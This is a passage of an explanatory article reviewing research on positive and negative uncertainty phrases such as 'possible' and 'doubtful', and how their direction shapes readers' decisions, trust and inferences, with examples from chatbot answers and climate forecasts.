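# Positive and negative uncertainty phrases in language model answers, and their effect on users

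## What it means for an uncertainty phrase to lean positive or negative

When language models can't be sure of an answer, they tend to express the doubt with phrases such as "possibly", "likely" or "I'm not sure". These phrases give the reader a rough idea of how probable something is. They also draw attention either to the chance that it is true or to the chance that it isn't. Suppose a chatbot has read a rental contract and puts the probability that the deposit is refundable at 30%. It could write "it is possible that the deposit is refundable" or "it is doubtful that the deposit is refundable". Both are consistent with 30%, but "possible" encourages the user to ask the landlord for the money, while "doubtful" encourages the user to give up on it.

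A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a statement as less than certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty in words, lists verbs such as "think" and "believe", modal verbs such as "might", and adverbs such as "probably". A verbal probability is a phrase that expresses how probable something is without a number, such as "likely" or "a small chance".

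An uncertainty phrase is positive if it draws attention to an event occurring, like "possible", "a chance" or "likely", and negative if it draws attention to the event not occurring, like "uncertain", "doubtful" or "unlikely". Negative phrases often contain "not" or "un-". The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen named this property directionality in the 1980s, partly in protest at decision researchers who treated words as poor substitutes for numbers. Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that any probability short of certainty implies both that the event may occur and that it may not. Adding "very" to a phrase is a quick way to check its direction, because "very likely" means more probable than "likely", while "very unlikely" means less probable than "unlikely".

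### The sentence-completion test

In *Yes, but it is uncertain* (1995), Teigen and Wibecke Brun turned the idea into a test. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture looking back on this work, calls it an "acid test" of a phrase's direction. It runs as follows:

1. Put the phrase into an unfinished sentence that breaks off at "because", for example "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...".
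2. Ask people to finish the sentence with a reason that makes sense to them.
3. Sort the reasons. Growing demand is a reason for the price rise, and newly opened oil fields are a reason against it.
4. Count them. If most people give reasons for the outcome, the phrase is positive. If most give reasons against it, the phrase is negative.

Participants only have to think about how the sentence would naturally continue, not about probability. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) illustrates this with a runner called Blacky. "It is possible that Blacky will win" naturally continues with a mention of Blacky's excellent shape, while "it is not certain that Blacky will win" continues with a mention of a recent injury.

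Teigen reports that people typically give only one kind of reason for a given phrase, and that almost all of them agree on which kind. Researchers have found the same contrast in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese. People give both kinds of reasons for "a fifty-fifty chance". A few phrases like "a small probability" are also ambiguous, because the noun suggests that the thing could happen while the adjective suggests that it probably won't. But "a slight possibility" is positive, even though it sounds almost as faint.

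Later researchers have varied the test. Juanchich and Villejoubert (2009), in *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, had French students put a suspect's probability of guilt into words, then rate how well a reason for guilt and a reason against it each suited the phrase they had chosen. The difference between the two ratings shows which way the phrase leans and how strongly. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, asked whether a speaker who uses the phrase is trying to draw attention to the event happening, to its not happening, or to both.

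### The oil-price example

A phrase that leans positive can suggest a lower probability than one that leans negative. Teigen gave an example in a 1987 talk in Cambridge, using two economic forecasters. Forecaster A says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and forecaster B says it is not quite certain that it will. Asked which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, two thirds of one group picked B. To them, "not quite certain" meant less than 100% but more than 50%, perhaps 70%. When another group was asked to imagine that the price did reach $20 and say which forecaster had been more right, two thirds picked A.

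B gave the event a higher probability than A did, and the event happened, so B made the better forecast. People still gave A the credit because A's phrase had pointed toward that outcome. This would be hard to understand if verbal probabilities were only imprecise numbers.

Teigen meant the example to illustrate something every speaker already knows. The two answers came from different groups, so the example doesn't show that any one person holds both views. *Verbal probabilities* (Teigen and Brun, 2003) gives better evidence for the second half of the example. It found that people rate positive phrases as more correct than negative ones when the event occurs, even when they think both phrases convey the same probability.

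### Level, strength, good news and the listener's number

A positive phrase can stand for a lower probability than a negative one. Official vocabularies make this easy to miss. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, which runs from "virtually certain" down to "exceptionally unlikely", every negative term stands for a low probability. But when Teigen and colleagues questioned 597 people in Britain and Ireland, the positive phrase "a chance" stood for about 42% on average and the negative phrase "not completely certain" for about 52%. People still said that "a chance" directs attention to the event happening and "not completely certain" to its not happening, though the contrast was milder than between "rather likely" and "rather unlikely" because a fair number answered "both". In a smaller sample of 43 Norwegian students, Juanchich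 and colleagues got nearly equal averages for two phrases that point opposite ways, 52.6% for "possible" and 48.1% for "not certain".

Direction also differs from the strength of the confidence expressed. An answer can carry a weakener, which marks it as uncertain, a strengthener, which marks it as certain, or neither. "It may be refundable" and "I'm not sure that it's refundable" both contain weakeners, so counting weakeners shows how often a model hedges but not which way the hedges lean. For instance, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave language models a list of seven descriptions running from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". "Somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" are one small step apart in strength on that list, but they are opposite in direction. The study scored the models on whether their choices respected the order of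 the list, which treats that step like any other.

A phrase's direction is separate from outcome desirability, which is whether the outcome is good or bad for the user. "You are unlikely to fail" uses a negative phrase to give good news. "There is a high risk of infection" is positive because it points toward the infection, even though infection is bad for the user. Direction concerns the outcome that the sentence names, so when coding real answers, "it is possible that the landlord will keep the deposit" counts as positive, though a user who wants the money back will hardly find it encouraging. The two properties aren't fully independent. Teigen points out that "it is quite doubtful that you will miss the train" sounds odd, as if the traveller were hoping to miss it. Some negative phrases seem to imply that somebody wants the outcome, so writers may avoid them when describing a bad one.

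Listeners agree more about a phrase's direction than about the probability it conveys. In one study that Teigen reviews, people translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, yet people readily agree that the phrase points away from the event. Similarly, if a chatbot uses "possible" for a 30% chance, the user may not take it to mean 30%. For a user deciding whether to try to recover a deposit, the direction may well be clearer than the probability. The experiments on decisions in the next section support this.

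### Numbers lean too

Numerical probabilities such as "30%" also have a direction, though it is weaker than that of phrases and usually positive. When Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences of the form "The team has an X% chance of success, because ...", most of the completions were reasons for success. These were more common at high percentages than at low ones, but even at 30% they made up about half of the completions. When the outcome was undesirable, most completions gave reasons why it would happen even at lower percentages than that. Teigen and colleagues got a similar result when they asked what a speaker was drawing attention to. People told that a rise in a stock was "30–40% likely" said that the speaker was mainly drawing attention to a rise.

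Percentages probably lean positive because they name only one of the two outcomes. "A 30% chance that the deposit is refundable" mentions the refund, and the reader has to work out the 70% chance of no refund. These sentences also contain the words "chance" and "likely", which are themselves positive phrases, so the experiments can't show how much of the lean comes from the numeral and how much from the word beside it. Either way, a percentage is not a perfectly neutral baseline for comparing the words.

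### Can the numbers predict the direction?

*Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) reports that the numbers people attach to a phrase help quite a lot in guessing its direction, so direction and probability are not fully separate.

A membership function records the vague meaning of a phrase as a curve instead of a single number. To find one person's membership function for "likely", a researcher asks how well the word describes a probability of 0, then 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 1. The researcher gives each answer a value between 0, if the word doesn't fit that probability at all, and 1, if it fits perfectly. These values form the curve μ(*p*). Its peak is the probability *p* that the phrase fits best, where μ(*p*) is highest. For most phrases the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, but the curve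 for "certain" only rises and the curve for "impossible" only falls.

In two experiments, Budescu and colleagues collected these ratings and also had participants complete sentences, which gave each phrase both a curve and a measured direction. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) reports that positive phrases had peaks above 0.5 and a long tail toward the low probabilities, while negative phrases tended to have peaks below 0.5 and a long tail toward the high ones. This pattern held across different contexts. Juanchich and Villejoubert put the rate of correct predictions at 85%. There was only limited support for a further hypothesis, that strong modifiers make a phrase's direction more pronounced.

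This result is the best evidence for a purely quantitative view, on which direction is a by-product of the range of probabilities that a phrase covers. Teigen and Brun have resisted that view, arguing that verbal probabilities "do not arrive in our heads as a set of numbers". How strongly the 85% supports it depends on the phrases included in the calculation. With phrases like "likely" and "unlikely", the positive ones convey high probabilities and the negative ones low probabilities, so any sensible rule will classify them correctly. But Teigen notes that positive and negative phrases can be chosen to spread more evenly over the scale, and a rule based on the peak should do worse on those. It would probably misclassify a pair like "a chance" at 42% and "not completely certain" at 52%. This pair doesn't clearly refute the quantitative view, because the figures are averages of single estimates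 and not peaks of curves, and the tails of the curves might still indicate the direction.

The probability that a positive phrase conveys can change considerably with context. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 112 students in Leeds what probability a speaker might have in mind when saying "possibly" or "probably". With neutral content, such as a coming snowstorm, the median peak for "possibly" was 0.55. With a criticism or an imposition, such as "you have possibly made a big mistake", it rose to 0.74, presumably because the students took the hedge for politeness. For "probably", the median peak rose from 0.66 to 0.85. All four peaks were still above 0.5, which fits the rule for positive phrases.

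A table of phrases and their probabilities can't replace a test of whether the phrases a language model uses lean positive or negative. Inferring a phrase's direction from its probability seems least reliable near the middle of the scale, where a model can choose between "possible" and "not certain".

### Which phrase a model chooses, and what probability it attaches

Which phrase a model uses for a given probability and what probability it assigns to a phrase are separate questions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested both in 19 models. They gave each model a number *x* between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the phrase back and asked for a number, *x̂*. The distance |*x* − *x̂*| shows how consistent the two answers are.

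A model can score perfectly on this measure whichever way its phrases lean. Suppose one model turns 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 30, while another turns 30 into "a slight possibility" and that phrase back into 30. Both have zero error, but they would give opposite hints to a user with a deposit at stake.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 uncertainty phrases with the average probability that people assign to each, and recorded which ones models use in their answers. They then fitted a new number to each phrase based on how often the answers containing it were correct. This number concerns calibration, the agreement between the confidence expressed and how often the answers are right. It can differ both from what people understand by the phrase and from the number the model would give if asked to translate it. The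 table ranks phrases by probability but doesn't record whether they lean positive or negative.

Directional bias means choosing positive phrases, or negative ones, more often than some stated baseline when the underlying probability is the same. A study of phrase choice can miss this bias if it restricts the options. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave their models a list of seven likelihood terms, with three grades of "likely" or "certain" at the top, "about as likely as not" in the middle, and three grades of "unlikely" at the bottom. A model can describe a 25% probability accurately only by picking a negative phrase from this list, because it has no positive phrase for a low probability, such as "small chance". Detecting directional bias requires a setting in which the model can word the same probability either way, and a check, such as the sentence-completion test, of whether the phrases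 it picks are positive or negative.

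## Experiments on people: how a phrase's direction changes decisions

If people act on a forecast of "likely" and ignore a forecast of "unlikely", they may just be responding to the higher probability. To isolate the effect of direction, experimenters need to compare what people do after reading a positive or a negative phrase that conveys about the same probability.

In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) tested how a phrase's direction affects decisions about a medical treatment. People recommended the treatment when told it had "some possibility" of success, but not when told its success was "quite uncertain", even if they judged the probability of a cure to be the same.

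Under a simple account of rational choice, a phrase's direction shouldn't change decisions if people learn only a probability from it. Suppose a treatment has a probability *p* of working, a benefit *B* if it works and a drawback *C* whether or not it works. It is worth trying if *pB* > *C*. Replacing "some possibility" with "quite uncertain" changes none of these quantities, so it shouldn't change the recommendation. Teigen thinks people learn more than the probability, because they hear these phrases as recommendations or warnings that reflect the speaker's attitude.

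In two other experiments in the 1999 paper, participants predicted the decisions of people who described their own chances of success. They expected someone who used a positive phrase to decide differently from someone who used an equivalent negative one. Because participants were predicting other people's decisions rather than making their own, these experiments are weaker evidence about decisions than the treatment experiment.

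### The landslide game

Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, built a game in which people made many choices and saw the result of each, instead of recommending a single treatment to an imaginary patient and never learning the outcome. The researchers took the phrases for low and medium probabilities from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale and wrote a positive counterpart for each, such as "a small probability" for "unlikely" and "a very small probability" for "very unlikely".

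The researchers first checked that the two vocabularies differed in direction. In two surveys of 100 people each, participants rated how well reasons for and against an event suited each phrase. The IPCC's phrases for low probabilities suited reasons against the event much better than reasons for it. Their positive counterparts also suited reasons against it better, but by a smaller margin. So for low probabilities, the game compared strongly negative phrases with weakly negative ones. The positive phrases clearly pointed toward the event only in the middle range, from 33% to 66%. Nearly 200 American and nearly 200 British participants read the two vocabularies as conveying similar probabilities, except that the British participants gave a higher number to the positive phrase for the middle range.

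In the game, 55 people from a university's pool of volunteers played a landslide expert. It ran as follows:

1. The player reads a forecast, such as "it is unlikely that there will be a landslide".
2. The player decides whether to evacuate the area.
3. The computer draws the outcome at random. The chance of a landslide is 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%, depending on the forecast.
4. The player wins 20 points for a needed evacuation, loses 5 for a needless one, loses 50 for staying when a landslide comes, and gets nothing for staying when it doesn't.

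There were eight forecasts, four from each vocabulary, and each player saw each of them six times, which made 48 decisions.

If the chance of a landslide is *p*, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 5 points on average, and staying earns −50*p*. Evacuating is better when 75*p* > 5, or when *p* is above about 7%. A player who knew the true chances would therefore score highest on average by evacuating at every level except 1%.

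Players evacuated more often after the positive phrases than after the negative ones at every level of probability. They stayed through a landslide in 6% of decisions with the positive phrases and 11% with the negative ones. They evacuated needlessly in 31% of decisions with the positive phrases and 17% with the negative ones. The positive phrases led to more wrong decisions in total, 37% against 28%, but players still earned more points with them because staying through a landslide lost ten times as many points as evacuating needlessly.

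The positive phrases made players more likely to act, which was usually the better choice in this game, but they didn't make anyone better at judging the risk. If the two penalties had been swapped, acting more often would have lost players points. Juanchich and colleagues accept this, and suggest that negative phrases may work better where false alarms do the greater harm, as in criminal justice.

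Whether a phrase encourages caution also depends on which outcome it describes. "It is unlikely that the flood wall will hold" should make people more careful than "there is a chance that the flood wall will hold". The game did not test this prediction, because every forecast in it was about a landslide happening.

Players evacuated more as the rounds went on. The phrases made less difference to their results in the middle rounds than in the first and last ones, so practice didn't steadily remove the effect. At mid-range probabilities, evacuations after the negative phrase rose over time, while those after the positive phrase stayed about level, probably because they were already near the maximum.

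After the game, players rated the forecasts with negative phrases as more useful for deciding, except in the middle range, where they preferred the positive ones. Then they imagined a community that had relied on one of the forecasts, stayed put and suffered many casualties. They blamed the forecaster less, and would trust them more next time, if the forecast had used a positive phrase.

This is weak evidence that people trust positive phrases more in general. The players judged forecasters only after a landslide that the community had failed to prepare for, and a negative phrase had pointed away from that outcome. Nobody asked whom they would trust after a needless evacuation, when they might well have put less trust in the forecaster who used the positive phrase.

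### "Unlikely" against "a small possibility"

In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) tested the same vocabulary on far more people, with 4,150 participants across eight experiments. They registered their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data, and mostly measured what people believed after reading a forecast.

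The second experiment has the cleanest comparison. About half of its 481 British participants saw "it is unlikely", and the rest saw "there is a small possibility". On average, people interpreted "unlikely" as a 24% probability and "a small possibility" as 19%. They then completed a sentence about a flood by choosing one of two reasons, that the area is close to the river or that it is far from the river. The reason against a flood was chosen by 97% of those who saw "unlikely" and 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". The small gap in probability can't explain this difference, because people gave "unlikely" the higher number.

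The first experiment, with 301 participants, tested four phrases that people interpreted as a 15% to 19% chance. The share who chose a reason against the flood happening was 91% for "unlikely", 86% for "the likelihood is low", 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility". "The likelihood is low" is strongly negative even though it contains no "not" or "un-", so a writer can't avoid negative phrases just by avoiding negations.

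"Unlikely" also made people think of more extreme outcomes. Participants in the second experiment saw a chart of 200 climate models, which predicted a sea level rise of 50 to 90 centimetres. They then completed a sentence such as "it is unlikely that the sea level will rise by ... cm". With "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that none of the models predicted, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". People who correctly answered three questions about the chart did this just as often as the others, so misreading the chart doesn't explain it. If "unlikely" brings to mind outcomes that the evidence practically rules out, a reader may not prepare for a 20% risk that somebody has called unlikely.

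#### Agreement, evidence and concern

Participants also imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist said either that a three-degree rise was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. When the scientist said "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

The third experiment used newspaper headlines because a television discussion might lead people to expect an argument. Its 414 participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a forecast and how far it was based on objective evidence. For a forecast of warming in Australia, the positive phrase raised perceived agreement by more than one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 1.17) and perceived evidence by about three quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.77). For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the effect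 on agreement was small (*d* = 0.21), and the effect on evidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the fifth experiment, 802 people read one of four statements, each presented as coming from the IPCC. The table gives the averages.

| Statement about warming of 3 °C | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Said it draws attention to warming reaching 3 °C | Concern (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
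| It is unlikely that warming will reach it | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The wording changed what people thought the statement drew attention to and how many scientists they thought agreed with it. But it didn't measurably change how concerned they were about climate change, which Juanchich and colleagues hadn't expected. One participant said the negative wording could be alarming because it seemed to deny how serious the problem was.

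The last row shows that using a positive phrase to describe the opposite outcome does not always avoid the problem. "Likely" is a positive phrase, but when it described warming *not* reaching 3 °C, people responded much as they did to "unlikely". In the fourth experiment, which avoided the word "not", people saw more agreement behind "likely to be less than 2 °C" than behind "unlikely to be more than 2 °C".

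In the sixth experiment, people instead rated how much concern and action the statement was meant to trigger, and they gave the positive phrase higher ratings. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because they were judging the message, not reporting their own feelings. The paper's discussion still concludes that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern, which is more than the fifth experiment supports.

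#### What people already believed

The 873 participants in the sixth experiment also said beforehand how much change they expected. Some then read a forecast about British temperatures rising by more than 2.3 °C if emissions were low, and others read about a rise of more than 4.1 °C on current trends. The positive phrase increased perceived agreement and evidence for the lower figure, but not reliably for the higher one. Participants tended to expect more warming than the lower figure, and Juanchich and colleagues suggest that the negative phrase reduced perceived agreement and evidence when it played down something participants thought would happen.

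This allows another explanation for the results on agreement. Somebody who is sure that temperatures will rise by more than 2.3 °C will think that "unlikely" is wrong, and may assume that most scientists think so too. That person will find "a small probability" just as wrong, but its direction matches their belief. Some of the apparent disagreement among scientists could then be the participants' own disagreement with the forecast. The effect might be smaller for a user who asks a question without a firm expectation of the answer.

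### Two forecasts in the same direction

People often have to combine several uncertain statements, and direction affects how they do it. Teigen and Brun's 1999 paper included an experiment on two kinds of reasoning error. The first concerns conjunctions. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People sometimes make the error of judging two "likely" events to be more likely together than one of them alone. Negative phrases led to fewer of these errors, since it is easy to see that a combination of two uncertain outcomes is very uncertain. Positive phrases led to fewer errors about disjunctions, where at least one of the events has to happen, which can't be less probable than either event alone. So neither direction makes people better at reasoning about probability in general, but each helps when it happens to push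 toward the right answer.

Similarly, when two people forecast the same event, two positive phrases together make it seem more probable than one alone does, and two negative phrases make it seem less probable. Teigen and colleagues call this the reinforcement effect.

In earlier work, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that people who saw two forecasts of "rather likely" judged the event to be more than "rather likely", and that people who saw two forecasts of "rather unlikely" judged it to be less than "rather unlikely". They attributed this to whether the forecast probabilities were high or low. But "likely" is both high and positive, and "unlikely" is both low and negative, so their phrases couldn't separate the effect of probability from the effect of direction.

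Teigen and colleagues added "a chance" and "not completely certain", the pair in which the positive phrase means a lower probability (about 42%) than the negative one (about 52%). Participants read one analyst's forecast that a stock would rise and rated the likelihood of the rise from 1 to 10. They then read a second analyst's identical forecast and rated the likelihood again.

| Both analysts used | Rating after one forecast | Rating after two | Change |
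|---|---|---|---|
| "a chance" | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| "rather likely" | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| "not completely certain" | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| "rather unlikely" | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| 30–40% | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |
| 60–70% | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |

Ratings moved in the direction of the repeated phrase. A second "a chance" raised the rating, although people put its probability below 50%, and a second "not completely certain" lowered it, although people put that phrase slightly above 50%. Nobody who gave a rating of 5 or below after the first "a chance" gave a lower one after the second. Numerical forecasts acted like weak positive phrases, and even two forecasts of 30–40% raised the rating.

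The ratings on the 10-point scale make the contrast slightly less striking. People gave a rise a slightly higher rating after a single "a chance" than after a single "not completely certain", whereas the percentages had the opposite order. But the difference in ratings was too small to be reliable.

The effect also appeared when the two analysts disagreed. In an experiment with 920 people, some judged two forecasts separately and others judged them together. Estimates for "a chance" and "rather likely" averaged about 50% when people judged them separately, but people who judged them together gave an estimate of 54%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the separate estimates averaged about 40% and the combined estimate was 33%. In another experiment, the same people made both judgments, and the results were much less clear because they gave most weight to whichever forecast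 came second.

When people could answer with a phrase, most repeated what the analysts had said. Of the 98 who read "a chance" twice, 27 moved up to "a fair chance" and 8 moved down to "a small chance". Of the 102 who read "not certain" twice, 9 moved down and 3 moved up. The upward effect is quite convincing in these answers, but the evidence for the downward effect comes from the 12 people who changed the phrase.

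It isn't obvious that reinforcement is a mistake. Suppose two analysts have independent evidence, and each starts from the same prior probability *q* and arrives at *p*. Bayes' rule gives the combined odds as

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]² ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

If two analysts each start at 20% and arrive at 42%, their combined evidence supports about 68%, but if they each start at 50%, it supports about 34%. So a listener who takes "a chance" to mean "more probable than you'd think" is right to raise their estimate after hearing it twice, if the analysts are independent. If the second analyst only repeated the first, the estimate shouldn't change. The participants couldn't know which was the case.

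### Words compared with numbers

Several experiments compare a negative phrase with a number instead of with a positive phrase. Numbers, like positive phrases, tend to point toward the event. Direction should therefore matter when the probability is low, because "unlikely" points away from the event and "20% chance" points toward it. It should matter little when the probability is high, because "likely" and "70% chance" both point toward the event.

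Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this by asking people how credible they found a forecaster once they knew the outcome. When the forecast had given a low probability, people found the forecaster more credible for using words if the forecast turned out right, and for using a number if it turned out wrong. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. A general preference for numbers would not explain these results. A phrase that points clearly away from an event makes the forecaster more credible than a number does if the event doesn't happen, and less credible if it does. This suggests that the forecasters in the landslide game lost trust over "unlikely" because the landslide came, and might have gained trust if the area had stayed safe.

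A second experiment by Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that the reverse was true of numbers.

Four later experiments, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, tested how people make decisions based on a hypothetical financial expert's forecast, given in words or in numbers. When the probability was low, participants interpreted the words more pessimistically than the equivalent numbers. They also inferred recommendations that matched the forecast's direction, and these inferences statistically accounted for the effect of format on their decisions. This fits the idea that people hear "unlikely to rise" as "don't buy". But words also differ from numbers in precision, so comparing two phrases isolates the effect of direction better.

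Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, argue that words like "likely" put people off because they are more ambiguous than numbers. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the two should be worth the same, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A reader can't be sure whether "likely" means 65% or 85%, so it may seem a worse bet than "75%".

They tested this with 200 people in Britain and real bonus payments. Each participant learned the chance of winning 200 pence in a lottery, either as a number or as one of the IPCC's phrases, and then drew a ticket. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. Sellers received the offer, not the price they had named, so they gained nothing by naming a price other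 than what the ticket was worth to them.

Bodenberger and Thommes also asked the group shown words what number each phrase meant to them, and gave weight only to people whose answers were close to the numbers shown to the other group. After this adjustment, the average asking price for a ticket was about 23 pence lower when it was "likely" to win than when it had a 75% chance. It was about 14 pence lower for "about as likely as not" than for 50%, and about 10 pence lower for "unlikely" than for 25%, though this last difference was not statistically significant.

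If direction explained these results, words and numbers would have had different effects at "unlikely" and similar effects at "likely". The results were nearly the opposite. Ambiguity can explain the 23-pence difference between "likely" and "75%", but direction can't, because both lean positive. Direction may partly explain the 14-pence difference for "about as likely as not", because people in the 2020 surveys found that phrase neutral, while numbers lean positive.

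The result for "unlikely" is weak evidence against direction, though. Its standard error was about 11 pence, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 32 pence to a rise of about 12. People who knew that a ticket had a 1% chance of winning also asked for 75 pence on average, when its expected value was 2 pence. With valuations that far off, the lottery may have been a poor way to detect a subtle effect at low probabilities. Bodenberger and Thommes suggest that some people may like ambiguity when the odds are poor, which could have cancelled out the discouraging effect of "unlikely".

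Ambiguity aversion doesn't easily explain the results of the experiments with matched phrases, because both groups read words rather than numbers, and "a small possibility" is about as vague as "unlikely".

### Stated choices and real ones

In a University of Oslo thesis, participants treated verbal probabilities mainly as information about probability, and direction influenced them less. This gives some reason for caution about how much direction matters, though the thesis doesn't conclude that people ignore it.

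This is compatible with the other results. Players in the landslide game also evacuated more often when the stated probability was higher, so they were using both the probability and the phrase's direction. An experiment that holds probability constant can show that direction has an effect, but not how large it is compared with that of a large change in probability. Direction probably matters most when the probability alone doesn't settle the decision. For example, a tenant with a 90% chance of recovering a deposit will probably ask for it however the chatbot phrases the answer.

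Phrases described as matched in probability usually have only similar averages, so individual readers may still interpret them differently. Someone who reads "unlikely" as 5% and "a small possibility" as 25% has a good numerical reason to treat them differently. Teigen and colleagues addressed this in their last reinforcement experiment by looking separately at people who thought the phrase they had read meant about 50%, and direction still had an effect.

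Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short invented situations in which people say what they would think or do. Because the experimenter controls the wording, and usually assigns it at random, a vignette can show that the phrase caused the difference in answers, but not how large the difference would be when the decision has real consequences. In the landslide game, choices had consequences, but only in points, and players saw positive and negative phrases mixed together. Someone who sees "unlikely" and "a small probability" in the same session may decide that they mean different things. Only the lottery paid people according to their choices, but its stakes were at most two pounds, and it compared words with numbers, not positive phrases with negative ones.

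Vignettes also leave out most of what people normally know. The patient considering a treatment has no symptoms and no doctor to question, so participants have little besides the phrase to go on. This probably exaggerates its influence. A real tenant can read the contract, ask a friend or ask the chatbot to be more precise. On the other hand, participants are asked to think about the sentence, while a tenant in a hurry may read "it is doubtful" and give up on writing to the landlord without checking further, so the experiments could also understate the phrase's influence.

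## Why speakers choose a direction, and what listeners infer from it

A tenant who gives up on a deposit after reading "it is doubtful" may be assuming that the writer chose that phrase for a reason. Writers can usually describe the same chance positively or negatively. Teigen described to a class a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one top prize of $1,000. About 80% of the students completed the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ..." with $1,000. They also completed "it is almost impossible to win ..." with $1,000. Both sentences fairly describe a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the probability alone can't determine which one a speaker uses.

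Pragmatics, the study of what people communicate beyond the literal meaning of their words, offers an explanation of why the choice between a positive and a negative phrase affects listeners. Listeners assume that the speaker had a reason for picking one phrase over the alternatives, and they try to work out what it was. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what listeners can learn this way.

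They start from descriptions that are logically equivalent, such as "the cup is a quarter full" and "the cup is three-quarters empty". If either is true, so is the other. But a listener learns more than the fact about the cup. The listener also learns that somebody chose to describe it as a quarter full. Suppose that a speaker chooses between phrases A and B, and that *K* is some circumstance that matters to the listener's decision. If

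P(speaker says A | *K*) > P(speaker says A | not *K*)

then it follows that

P(*K* | speaker says A) > P(*K* | speaker says B)

By Bayes' rule, hearing A multiplies the odds of *K* by P(A | *K*) / P(A | not *K*), which is more than 1. Hearing B multiplies them by P(B | *K*) / P(B | not *K*), which is less than 1 because the speaker says B whenever they don't say A.

People who react differently to two equivalent descriptions aren't necessarily being irrational, because listeners can learn more than a probability from a speaker's choice of phrase. The simple account of rational choice leaves this out, since it assumes they learn only the probability. What else they can learn depends on why speakers choose one phrase over the other.

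### Higher or lower than expected

Speakers often choose a description by comparing the present state with an earlier or expected one, called the reference point. *Decisions based on verbal probabilities* (Honda, Matsuka and Ueda, 2017) describes how McKenzie and Nelson (2003) showed this with a 500 ml glass containing 250 ml of water. People called the glass "half full" more often if it had started empty than if it had started full. Listeners who heard only the description could infer how much water had been there before.

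Speakers' choice of direction depends on more than the reference point. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, examined how people describe something with two parts, such as passes and failures in an exam. People tend to name the part that has grown, but they also tend to name the larger part. If the same is true of probabilities, a writer might call a 30% chance of a refund "doubtful" only because no refund is the likelier outcome. A reader who inferred that the writer had expected a higher chance would then be mistaken.

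Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010), in *Is guilt 'likely' or 'not certain'?*, tested how reference points affect the uncertainty phrases people expect. Participants read about criminal profilers who told the police how probable it was that a suspect was guilty. In one experiment, a profiler revised an earlier estimate, and in another, a profiler gave a higher or lower estimate than a previous speaker. In both, participants expected a positive phrase when the new estimate was higher and a negative phrase when it was lower. According to Teigen, a speaker who has moved from 30% to 60% will typically say "probable", while one who has moved from 90% to 60% will say "not certain".

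In the third experiment, participants chose phrases for two different suspects, and the contrast between the two probabilities did not affect whether the phrases were positive or negative. A higher probability for something else is apparently not enough to produce a negative phrase, and the speaker has to be responding to an earlier estimate of the same thing. Juanchich and colleagues conclude that direction is mainly argumentative, with speakers using positive phrases to argue for moving up from a lower probability and negative phrases to argue for moving down from a higher one. If a user writes "I'm sure I'll get my deposit back" and the real chance is 60%, "that's not certain" is a natural reply. If the user had already assumed the money was lost, "there's a good chance" would be more natural.

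Honda and Yamagishi (2017) found that speakers who had to convey a 50% chance preferred positive phrases if they had expected less than 50%, and negative phrases if they had expected more. Listeners who heard a positive phrase inferred that the speaker had expected a lower chance than they inferred from a negative phrase. Dhami and Mandel report in their review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, that listeners didn't draw such inferences from exact percentages.

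Honda and colleagues used this finding to explain why a phrase's direction changes decisions about a treatment. They asked 60 Japanese students how strongly they would recommend acupuncture to a friend with migraines, given a physician's opinion worded in one of 16 ways. The students recommended it more strongly after positive phrases than after negative ones that conveyed a similar probability. In the researchers' model, people judge how good a probability is by ranking it among other probabilities that come to mind:

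*r* = (*R* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

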